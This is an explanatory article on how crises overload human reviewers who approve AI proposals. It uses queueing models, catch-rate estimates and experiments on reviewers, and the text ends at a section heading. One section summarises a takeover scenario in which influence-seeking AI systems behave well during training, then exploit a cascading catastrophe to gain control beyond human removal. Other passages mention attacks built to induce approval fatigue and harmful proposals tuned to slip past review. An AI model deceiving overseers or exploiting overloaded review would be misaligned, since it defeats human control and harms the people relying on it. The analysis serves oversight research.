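# Human Review of AI Decisions When a Crisis Multiplies Them

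## How a crisis overloads human review of AI decisions

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an artificial intelligence system suggests before the suggestion takes effect. Lawmakers rely on this check in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and deal with anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, argues that such rules depend on reviewers being able to scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. An emergency makes this harder because it can multiply the decisions while the number of reviewers stays the same.

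In an imaginary hospital group, an AI system watches the computer network and suggests actions, such as disconnecting a laptop or locking a user's account, which take effect only if the analyst on duty approves them. On an ordinary day the system makes 50 suggestions in an eight-hour shift, so the analyst has a little under ten minutes for each. That is long enough to phone a ward and learn that a suspicious laptop is running a scanner with a patient inside it. On the first day of an attack on the network, the system makes 500 suggestions. The analyst has less than a minute for each, and the ward has stopped answering its phone. The figures of 50 and 500 come from *The most underrated AI investment*, a Business Today opinion column about the growth in decisions that any office may see once it adopts AI. The column warns that at 500 a day, review can become approval without anyone deciding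 that it should.

Each suggestion on that desk is a *proposal*, an action or decision that an AI system puts forward and a person must approve before it takes effect. The analyst is a *human in the loop*, since nothing happens until a person approves. A person *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. Companies blur the two roles. Doug Shepherd, a security expert at the internet firm Cloudflare, says in Heute's *KI-Kontrolle durch Menschen oft nur Schein* that someone who can report a problem but cannot stop it stands beside the loop.

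*Review capacity* is the number of proposals a group of reviewers can examine properly in an hour. If the analyst needs eight minutes to examine each proposal properly, they can review 60 in an eight-hour shift. That is enough for an ordinary day, but the emergency brings more than eight times as many proposals as the desk can handle.

*Rubber-stamping* means approving without an examination that could have led to a refusal. The time an approval takes does not by itself show whether the reviewer made such an examination. Automation bias and approval fatigue both make rubber-stamping more likely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, reprinted from the Financial Times, gives the example of students who followed a robot away from the fire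 exits in a simulated emergency. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate, whereas automation bias can mislead a fresh reviewer on the first proposal of the day.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument that a crisis defeats human review depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They concern how many AI decisions need review, how many people can review, and what reviewers do when there are more decisions than they can handle.

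A crisis raises the number of proposals because it produces more events that call for a decision, and an AI system can easily turn each event into a proposal. Lending in a pandemic and target selection in a war are examples. According to the Financial Times column, battlefield systems that leave the final decision to people can still vastly increase the number of potential targets. The effect grows where several AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps) work together, because activity compounds with the number of agents, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. An adversary could also increase the number of proposals deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. Counting proposals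 per hour before and after a shock would test whether a crisis raises their number. It will not do so everywhere, since an agent that books business travel, for example, has little to propose during a lockdown.

Review capacity does not rise with the number of AI proposals, and it may fall. New reviewers need training and authority, which an office usually cannot provide quickly. Some existing reviewers may fall ill or be moved to more urgent duties. Those who remain face unfamiliar cases that take longer to examine, so capacity can drop even if everyone turns up for work. An office can check its capacity by counting the trained reviewers on duty and timing a proper examination under the new conditions. An office that keeps trained reviewers in reserve might find that its capacity has kept up.

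Reviewers respond to overload by checking proposals less carefully and approving them. Overload does not make this inevitable. Reviewers could instead let a queue build, though it would grow without limit if proposals kept arriving faster than they could be reviewed, or they could refuse whatever nobody has examined. Neither option lets a bad proposal through unexamined, but both can do harm in an emergency. Heute reports that a hacked computer cannot wait thirty minutes for a person's sign-off while the attack spreads.

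Overloaded reviewers are likely to approve AI decisions rather than delay them, because a delay brings complaints within the hour, while a mistaken approval may come to light weeks later or never. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that lack of time and productivity targets move officials from deliberate scrutiny to routine acceptance, because going along with the system becomes socially and cognitively rational. In Spatola's research, AI assistance that supplied direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on it then missed even obvious errors. This supports the part of the claim about reliance, but it does not show that a sudden surge has the same effect as long exposure.

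An office would see a high approval rate if its reviewers had stopped looking, but also if its AI system had improved. The *catch rate*, the share of bad proposals that reviewers stop, is a better measure of whether they are still checking. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known-bad outputs in the approval stream, and comparing what reviewers catch under working load with what careful examination finds when time is ample. A low catch rate would show that the organisation was relying on the AI system and not on the reviewer. It would not by itself prove that approving quickly was the wrong policy, since an organisation might accept some errors to avoid a deadly delay.

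### When many desks fail on the same day

At one hospital, overloaded review leads to some wrong decisions. For AI risk, the larger worry is that a single shock could overload many such review desks at once. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe of this general kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). In training, developers search over many possible patterns of behaviour and keep those that score well. A pattern that seeks influence for its own sake would score well too, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often such patterns would arise, but finds it very plausible that they would arise by default. People can suppress them only while they understand more than the AI systems they are policing. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the policing has to be automated too, and the systems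 that do it come under the same training pressure.

In the second part of Christiano's story, there is a shock such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems respond badly and make the disturbance worse, which pushes more systems further from their training conditions, and those fail too. People also fail, because they are afraid and the usual incentives have broken down. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided humans could stay robust without a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on brittle machines. Influence-seeking systems, which had behaved well while it benefited them, now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the catastrophe, and people can probably no longer get rid of them.

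No one in this story approves AI decisions, so its connection to human review is an inference. The connection applies only to the spread from a few failing systems to many. A failing system disturbs others through its actions, and a reviewer who must approve those actions can stop the spread if they have time to look, but not if they are rubber-stamping. Reviewers' workload does not affect the earlier events, in which training produces influence-seeking systems. More time also would not help a reviewer who cannot tell a harmful proposal from a sound one, and Christiano, in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, expects numerous, fast and expert AI systems to make the world hard for people to understand. Overload therefore matters most for errors that a competent person would catch in ten minutes but miss in one.

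In the comments on Christiano's post, Richard Ngo disputed the motive it attributes to AI systems. He argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to police one another. Wei Dai replied that a system might expect to gain influence faster, or more surely, from a catastrophe than from working within the rules. He pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away without needing especially strong coordination. The exchange does not address systems that don't seek influence, which could still start the cascade by performing badly in unfamiliar conditions.

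Safety engineers usually guard against a single failure with defence in depth, which means using several protections so that some can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai (2025) stress that, for AI safety techniques, this strategy's success depends on how far the protections fail together. The AI system's own reliability is one protection and the human reviewer is another. A crisis can weaken both at once, because the system faces conditions unlike its training data while the reviewer faces a backlog of proposals. Multiplying their failure rates from quiet days will therefore underestimate the chance that both fail in a crisis.

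### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Reviewers may also be worn down before the emergency begins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents wear down the people meant to oversee them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

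Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person using an agent has two jobs, getting a task done and authorising the agent's steps. To judge a step properly, that person has to keep track of the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions, but the agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it. People therefore take shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for instance, assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Skills that people no longer practise then fade. Mitchell and colleagues take from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper the "irony of automation", in which the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when the operator has to step in. An emergency is such a moment, so an office that multiplies its number of reviewers by their usual speed may overstate how much they could review in a crisis.

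Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, which they do not claim to have observed. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on signs of user approval. If a tired reviewer approves whatever reads fluently, and developers count the approval as success, the system can drift towards confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careless approval even more likely.

The evidence that reviewers wear down is uneven. The argument relies on other people's research, much of it on automation in general or on AI users' own accounts of their flagging attention. It also cites brain recordings of people writing essays with AI help, which its proponents call initial evidence, but writing an essay is very different from reviewing an agent's decisions. To the objection that people will adapt as they did to search engines, proponents reply that a search engine returns a page for the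 user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect slow adaptation, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. Direct evidence is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI either uses controlled and mostly artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. It is plausible that reviewers wear down, but nobody can yet say by how much.

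### The case for keeping a person's approval

Despite these problems, Mitchell and colleagues still favor human oversight. They want developers and employers to support it better, because testing before release cannot identify everything a flexible agent might do. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that human oversight of agents will always be necessary, since an agent can go wrong both in turning a goal into a plan and in carrying out the plan. They expect better agents to fail less often, but they also expect rarer failures to make it easier for the person watching to grow complacent.

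One reason for human review is accountability. Nobody can punish an AI system or make it answer for what it did, as Reid and colleagues note, so an institution that wants someone to answer for a decision must have a person approve it. An overloaded reviewer can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish termed a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The analyst who approved 500 proposals in a shift signed for every one but may have examined few of them, and a signature supports accountability only if the signer had a real chance to refuse.

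A reviewer may also know things that the system does not. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, lists contextual judgment and clarifying what the user meant among the reasons to involve a person. At the hospital desk, the reviewer gets this kind of knowledge by phoning the ward. It should be most useful in an emergency, when the system's information is most likely to be out of date. But it is also the first thing reviewers lose when time runs short, because a minute is long enough to read a proposal but not to ask anyone about it.

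A third reason for human review is the power to stop the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system as well as the presence of a reviewer. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that approval becomes largely formal when the reviewer lacks usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene or a means of changing the outcome. An emergency most directly removes the time. The power to stop still survives a shortage of time better than the other two reasons do, because an analyst who cannot judge 500 proposals one by one can halt them all on noticing that something is badly wrong. Noticing is the hard part, and Passi and Singh remark that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it. Halting also does harm, which for a hospital under attack could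 exceed the harm from several wrong approvals.

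## What queueing theory predicts when proposals outrun reviewers

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can help predict whether reviewers will keep up with an AI system. It starts from three quantities: the *arrival rate* (the number of proposals that reach the desk in an hour), the *service time* (how long a reviewer spends on each one), and the number of reviewers on duty. Multiplying the arrival rate by the service time gives the hours of review work that arrive each hour. Dividing that by the number of reviewers gives the desk's *utilisation*, written as ρ (rho). At a utilisation of 0.8, reviewers are busy 80% of the time on average.

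When proposals arrive faster than reviewers can process them (a utilisation above 1), the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. Proposals also wait at lower utilisations, because they arrive in bunches and some take longer to review than others. Reviewers need spare capacity to clear a bunch, and time they spent idle at ten o'clock cannot be used on proposals that arrive at eleven. Busier reviewers have less spare capacity, so each bunch takes longer to clear and the next is more likely to arrive before they finish.

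For a single reviewer, the mean wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) service times, where ρ is utilisation, the share of time the reviewer is busy. Technion's lecture notes *Stochastic Markovian Service Station in Steady State* give this result under some standard simplifications: proposals arrive at random around a steady average, most reviews are short and a few are long, and the reviewer takes proposals in order of arrival. The mean wait is 1 service time at a utilisation of 50%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Halving the reviewer's idle time from 10% to 5% therefore roughly doubles the wait. An office that runs at 95% may look efficient on an ordinary day, but it has almost no spare capacity for a crisis.

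### Ten reviewers on an ordinary day

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten reviewers share one queue of proposals from an AI system. Each needs 6 minutes on average to examine a proposal properly, so together they can review 100 an hour. On an ordinary day, 80 proposals arrive each hour and take up 480 of the 600 available minutes of reviewer time, a utilisation of 0.8.

The mean wait comes from the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a new arrival finds everybody busy. The formula dates from 1917, and call centres still use it to plan staffing. The version here follows *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017), with the paper's unit of time set to 6 minutes.

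- The load is a = 80 × 6 ÷ 60 = 8, meaning that eight reviewers would be busy on average.
- Let X = a^10 ÷ 10! = 295.9.
- Let Y = 1 + a + a^2 ÷ 2! + … + a^9 ÷ 9! = 2,136.2.
- The probability of waiting is X ÷ ((1 − ρ)Y + X) = 295.9 ÷ (0.2 × 2,136.2 + 295.9) = 0.41.
- The mean wait is 0.41 × 6 ÷ (10 × 0.2) = 1.2 minutes.

So 59% of proposals get a reviewer at once, and the mean wait across all proposals is a little more than a minute. Much of the reason the wait is so short is that the reviewers share a queue. If each reviewer had a private queue of eight proposals an hour, utilisation would still be 0.8, but the mean wait would be four service times, or 24 minutes. As van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain, separate queues allow one reviewer to sit idle while proposals wait for another.

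The same formula shows how little extra work it takes to use up the slack.

| Proposals per hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.80 | 41% | 1.2 minutes |
| 90 | 0.90 | 67% | 4.0 minutes |
| 95 | 0.95 | 83% | 9.9 minutes |
| 99 | 0.99 | 96% | 58 minutes |

These are long-run averages, and a queue close to saturation takes many hours to reach them. A single hour at 99 proposals would do much less harm than the last row suggests.

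### The same desk with four times the proposals

In the crisis, arrivals rise to 320 an hour. That is 1,920 minutes of work for 600 minutes of reviewer time, a utilisation of 3.2. The Erlang C formula no longer applies because the queue never reaches a steady state.

If reviewers keep spending 6 minutes on each proposal, they clear 100 an hour and the backlog grows by 220 an hour. A proposal that arrives one hour into the surge has 220 others ahead of it and waits about 2 hours and 12 minutes. If the surge ends after three hours, 660 proposals are still waiting. Reviewers can then clear only 20 more proposals an hour than arrive, so they need another 33 hours to catch up. Waits this long amount to refusing actions such as disconnecting a hacked computer.

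To keep a queue from forming, reviewers can spend at most about 1.9 minutes (600 ÷ 320) on each proposal, and that assumes nobody is ever idle. Keeping utilisation at its ordinary 0.8 would leave 1.5 minutes. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Hiroki Naito expresses the same limit as an inequality in which volume multiplied by review time per item must not exceed capacity. Beyond that point, either some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. He describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The multiplication is hardly in doubt, but nobody has established how much time a proper review needs or how much is lost by cutting it short.

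The example therefore assumes that reviewers who spend t minutes on a proposal catch a share 1 − e^(−t/3) of the bad ones. Under this rule, they catch 28 of every 100 bad proposals in the first minute and only 5 more in the sixth, because they find the obvious faults first. The catch rate is 86% at 6 minutes and 47% at 1.9 minutes.

Suppose also that 2% of the AI system's proposals are bad. On the ordinary day that means 1.6 an hour, of which reviewers miss about 0.22, or one every four and a half hours. In the crisis it means 6.4 an hour, of which they miss about 3.4, or one every 18 minutes. Uncaught errors therefore rise about sixteenfold. Volume accounts for a factor of four, and the shorter examination accounts for almost another four, because reviewers miss 53% of bad proposals in the crisis, up from 14%.

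The desk's own records would give little warning of this. Reviewers stop about 1.4 bad proposals an hour on an ordinary day and 3.0 in the crisis, so they would appear to be working harder than ever to a manager who counts refusals. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions see and respond to only the errors that reviewers detect. Reid and colleagues call this condition "oversight saturation" and warn that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through.

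A crisis may also make the AI system less reliable. If its error rate triples to 6%, the desk receives 19.2 bad proposals an hour and misses about 10 of them. The number missed is about 47 times the ordinary figure because the increases in volume (four times), miss rate (nearly four times) and error rate (three times) multiply.

### When AI help shortens the task and lengthens the wait

So far the AI system has only made work for the desk. AI can also help people do their work, but *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows mathematically that a tool can cut the average time per task without shortening the queue. Silvia Bartolucci is a computer scientist at University College London, and Pierpaolo Vivo is a mathematician at King's College London.

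They treat a team as a single server with a fixed supply of human attention. Tasks arrive at random, and the team either does a task by hand or lets an AI system write a draft and then checks it. An AI-assisted task takes r + MR of human time, where r is the time spent checking, M is 1 if an error slips past the check and 0 if not, and R is the time later spent repairing the damage. Longer checks make a slip less likely, following the same kind of exponential curve as the one above, but the probability has a floor because no amount of checking would find some errors.

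Most AI-assisted tasks are therefore quick, while a few come back as long repair jobs. The effect on the queue follows from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a result from the 1930s for a single server:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean handling time

The quantity c² measures variation in handling times as their variance divided by the square of their mean. If AI help lowers the mean but raises c² enough, the wait gets longer. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. It arises because one long repair delays everyone behind it, while some of the time saved on quick tasks becomes idle time.

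In their main numerical case, a task takes an average of one hour by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI help, the check takes half an hour and 15% of tasks come back for repair, which lowers the mean to 51 minutes but raises c² to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI help, so the longer wait cancels the nine minutes saved on the average task.

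The variance wedge matters less in a crisis than it may seem to. It affects only the wait before someone starts a task. Once handling time is added, a result takes about 93 minutes in this case with or without AI help. The wedge also reverses as the team gets busier. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, AI help gives the shorter wait, because time saved shortens the wait most when a team has almost none to spare. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the formula gives waits of roughly five hours by hand and three with AI help. The wedge is therefore a problem for teams with some slack, where managers may mistake a shorter average handling time for faster service.

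Bartolucci and Vivo derive a different test for an overloaded desk. AI help can keep the queue from growing without limit only if checking and expected repairs take less time than doing the task by hand, and only if the team uses it for a large enough share of tasks. In their numerical case, AI help raises the team's maximum capacity from 1 task an hour to about 1.18. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, the team must use AI for at least 61% of them to keep the queue stable. An 18% gain would help in a mild surge but hardly matter in a fourfold one. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that AI help seems to take less work than it does when the repairs fall to customers or another department, since nobody then counts them.

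Repairs also matter for the ten reviewers. If each uncaught error later takes half an hour of their time, repairing the 3.4 errors an hour would use more than a sixth of their capacity. They would then have less time for each new proposal and would miss more errors, which would add more repairs. This cycle settles at about 1.5 minutes per proposal and 3.9 uncaught errors an hour. If repairs took longer, reviewers would have even less time per proposal and would miss more errors.

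The model is not based on workplace data, and Bartolucci and Vivo list calibration among the remaining work. They also hold the arrival rate fixed, as if tasks came from customers. An AI system that generates proposals sets its own arrival rate, so a faster system can use up any time its reviewers save.

### Why a sensible reviewer checks less

Thin checking under pressure looks like a lapse of discipline, and fatigue and automation bias do encourage it. Bartolucci and Vivo obtain it without either. In their model, a reviewer glances at an AI draft and forms an estimate, π, of the probability that it contains an error. The reviewer then chooses the checking time r that makes this total cost as small as possible:

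θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first term is the harm that time spent on this draft does to everything else in the queue, where θ (theta) is the harm from each additional hour. The second is the expected loss from missing an error, where K is the loss if an error escapes and κ (kappa) is the reviewer's skill at finding errors. Further checking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the second term by more than it adds to the first.

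A draft whose estimated risk π is below θ/(κK) isn't worth even the first minute of checking, so the reviewer passes it unchecked. Drafts above that threshold are checked for a time of (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ), which gets shorter as θ rises. A congested queue raises θ because each extra minute of checking delays more people, so a reviewer who correctly weighs errors against delay leaves more drafts unchecked and checks the others more briefly.

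The value of θ depends on the queue, and the queue depends on how long reviewers spend checking, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for a value at which the two agree. In their example, the arrival rate stays the same but risky drafts become more common. Checking and repairs then take more time, θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the threshold rises from a risk of about 11% to about 33%. By their formula, a draft with a 50% chance of being wrong would get 46 minutes of checking in the calmer case and 13 in the riskier one. Utilisation rises only from 0.50 to 0.62, so reviewers can ration their attention sharply while a manager still sees plenty of spare capacity.

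That example makes drafts riskier but leaves their number unchanged. Bartolucci and Vivo expect a higher arrival rate to raise the threshold too, but they call this plausible rather than automatic, because checking time and repair time also change with θ. The result may also not carry over to emergencies, because the threshold depends on θ/K and a crisis may raise both θ and K. If reviewer time becomes three times as valuable and a missed error ten times as damaging, the threshold falls, and a sensible reviewer checks more drafts than before and lets the queue grow.

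Whether a real reviewer would do so depends on which consequences that reviewer feels. A delay brings complaints sooner than a wrong approval does, so θ looks large and K looks small to the reviewer, whose calculation favours approval even where the institution's would not. Training reviewers to resist automation bias would not change this calculation. An institution would have to change the consequences, for instance by accepting delays openly or by tracing missed errors back to the reviewer while the case is still fresh. The model also assumes that reviewers can tell risky drafts from safe ones at a glance, and an attacker who learned the threshold could keep harmful proposals just below it.

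### What the sixteenfold figure rests on

The backlog calculation needs few assumptions. If 320 proposals arrive each hour and ten people can examine 100, then 220 are left over. The sixteenfold rise in uncaught errors is a much weaker claim and depends most on the shape of the catch-rate curve.

Laboratory research on speed and accuracy gives the exponential shape some support. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes success as growing exponentially towards a limit as people get more time. According to *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*, the psychologist Wickelgren also expected an initial delay, during which people do no better than chance, and a ceiling that extra time cannot raise. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fitted a curve with such a delay in a study where participants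 judged patterns of dots within limits of 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. Judging dots in a few seconds differs greatly from examining a proposal for several minutes, so these experiments suggest a family of curves but give little guidance on parameter values.

Models of factory inspection suggest another possible relationship between review time and catch rate. Some describe inspectors who search at random, while *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* models inspectors who search systematically. If a reviewer looks here and there, sometimes at the same place twice, the catch rate follows an exponential curve, but if the reviewer works down a checklist without repeating anything, it rises in proportion to time until the list is finished. The table compares four curves that all give an 86% catch rate at 6 minutes.

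| Assumed curve | Catch rate at 1.9 minutes | Uncaught errors per hour in the crisis | Multiple of the ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as in the example | 47% | 3.4 | 16 |
| Exponential, but no review can catch more than 90% | 58% | 2.7 | 12 |
| Checklist, gains in proportion to time | 27% | 4.6 | 21 |
| Two minutes of reading before any error can come to light | 0% | 6.4 | 30 |

The last row is the most troubling for complicated proposals. If a reviewer needs two minutes just to understand what the AI system is proposing, a 1.9-minute review achieves nothing, and the desk would do better to examine some proposals properly than to glance at all of them.

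The multiple changes even more if errors are easier or harder to find than the example supposes. If they are easy to spot, so that the 3 in the formula becomes 1, uncaught errors rise more than two hundredfold, but only from 0.004 an hour to just under one. If they are subtle, and the 3 becomes 12, uncaught errors rise less than sixfold, from about 1 an hour to 5.5. The desk with subtle errors misses more of them on both days, despite its smaller multiple. A large multiple mostly means that review worked well before the crisis, so the number of uncaught errors per hour is the better guide to danger.

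An office cannot work out its speed-accuracy curve from its approval logs. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* distinguishes the effect of the time people are allowed from the effect of the time they choose to take. Reviewers may spend longer on hard proposals and still get them wrong, which would make longer reviews look less accurate. To find the curve, somebody has to set the time limit and plant known errors. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry*, whose worked example is the inspection of aircraft structures, notes that changes to the whole system can improve quality and throughput together. For an office reviewing proposals, that might mean showing the evidence next to each proposal so that reviewers don't have to search for it.

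The example also assumes that errors are independent, so that each bad proposal has its own chance of being caught. Without this assumption, an average of 3.4 an hour would still get through if the catch rate stayed the same, but the hours would be very unequal. A corrupted data feed might produce 64 bad proposals in one hour and none in the next nine. About 34 would get through in that hour, perhaps all of them against machines in the same hospital. Errors with a common cause can also change the catch rate. A reviewer who recognises the fifth bad proposal of a kind may stop the other 59, which is much better than the example predicts. If all 64 are convincing for the same reason, ten reviewers may approve every one. Risk may also rise with volume. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a busy period often brings harder cases, so more tasks arrive and each needs more attention.

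The example also assumes that reviewers work as fast and spot errors as well in the eighth hour as in the first. Fatigue would lower the catch rate at every review time as approvals pile up. If tired reviewers found errors at three-quarters of the usual pace, the catch rate at 1.9 minutes would drop from 47% to 38%, and uncaught errors would rise from 3.4 to about 4 an hour. That increase is small compared with the effect of the surge itself. The model may overestimate uncaught errors in a surge that lasts only an hour or two, since reviewers might put in extra effort for that long.

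Tiredness does more damage if it slows people down. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) analyses queues in which customers who have had to wait take longer to serve. Usually either nobody is waiting and service runs at normal speed, or the queue is long and delayed customers occupy every server. A review desk could behave similarly, because the facts behind a proposal may change during a two-hour wait, and the reviewer then has to check them again. If delayed proposals took 8 minutes instead of 6, the ten reviewers could clear only 75 an hour. The ordinary flow is 80, so the desk would keep falling behind after the crisis ended.

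## Experiments on reviewers with less time or more to approve

Experiments with planted errors can test parts of the catch-rate curve that the ten-reviewer example assumed. One large experiment shows what happened as approval requests piled up, and several smaller ones limited reviewers' time. None combined the two pressures, as a crisis would.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

The large experiment used Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode the agent asks permission before it acts, so the user is a human in the loop who reviews each proposal. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated,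 but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that aims to block destructive or irreversible actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

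Even the early figure is far below the 86% that the ten-reviewer example assumes for an ordinary day. Reviewers who start at 17% can't get much worse in a crisis. If they drop to 5%, the share of bad proposals that get through rises from 83% to 95%. Four times as many proposals would then produce between four and five times as many uncaught errors, compared with sixteen times in the example. Almost all of that increase would come from the larger number of proposals.

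It is not clear why the catch rate fell. Testers may have tired, in which case breaks would help. They may also have learned from fifty harmless prompts that the next one was probably harmless too, and so checked less, as Bartolucci and Vivo's sensible reviewer would. Breaks would not change that reviewer's estimate of the risk, but occasional planted errors might. The group that met the command late may also have included more hasty people, since testers who click through quickly see more prompts. Anthropic does not report whether the command appeared at a random point, or how many testers met it after 50 prompts. Each tester met only one such command, so the study compares different people and does not track how any one person's scrutiny changes.

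If the decline depends on the number of prompts, it comes sooner in a surge. The analyst at the hospital desk reaches the fiftieth proposal at the end of an ordinary shift, but about 48 minutes into the first day of the attack.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also paid to work in a throwaway environment and had no stake in the code. They may reasonably have ignored a command that would alarm them in their own jobs, so 13.6% is a poor guide to how carefully developers protect their own systems. However, it probably helped the testers that they knew they were being evaluated and that the command was chosen to be clearly dangerous.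 Anthropic's logs from ordinary use, in which people approve 97% of permission prompts, are consistent with careless approval, but they don't show how many of those prompts deserved a refusal.

In the same study, the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because some commands were harder for both to recognise. Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Dung and Mai's warning about protections that fail together applies here, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who use AI for diagnosis, makes the same point about second readers.

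### Ten seconds to judge a tissue sample

The most relevant evidence on time limits comes from pathologists doing a routine part of their job, estimating what percentage of the cells in stained tissue are tumour cells. They do this because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. They usually make a quick estimate by eye, since counting the cells takes too long, and they often disagree. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made these estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen.

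In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) put a ten-second countdown on half of the images in each round, basing the limit on the average time of the fastest person in a pilot. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time, but participants could still enter a late answer. The AI system was a working one, so the experts faced realistic mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others.

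*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) presents the analysis that *Stuck on Suggestions* extends. In all three papers, 31 people began the experiment, 28 finished, and there were 560 AI-assisted estimates in total. The participants' ages and experience also match in the two papers that list them. The papers are three analyses of the same 28 people, so their agreement is not replication.

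The countdown made the experts rely more on the AI system. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for someone who ignores the advice, to 1, for someone who adopts it completely. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). A second calculation treated each final answer as a weighted combination of the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI system's. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI system's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

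The effect on accuracy was much less clear. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, a difference that was barely significant in a one-sided test. With AI help, the error rose from 11.7 to 12.2, which could easily be chance. In an analysis of all four conditions together, AI help reduced errors, but the countdown had no significant effect (p = 0.19), and AI help did not significantly change the countdown's effect (p = 0.46). Hurried experts with AI help had a smaller average error than unhurried experts without it. Some of that advantage may come from practice, since everyone used the AI system in the second round, on images they had already seen.

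Rosbach and colleagues also counted automation bias in a strict sense, meaning cases where an expert working alone had placed a sample on the correct side of 25% tumour cells (the share that one DNA-sequencing method requires) but moved it to the wrong side after seeing a faulty AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition, with the countdown and without it. Experts changed their verdict to match the AI's advice 67 times, correcting 29 errors and introducing 38.

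The countdown therefore did not make these reversals more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made them more severe, because the average error in the reversed cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. With 19 cases in each condition and errors that typically varied by almost 20 points, a gap of about eight points could well be chance. The evidence that experts relied more on the advice is stronger than the evidence that this did harm.

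### Who leans too heavily on the advice

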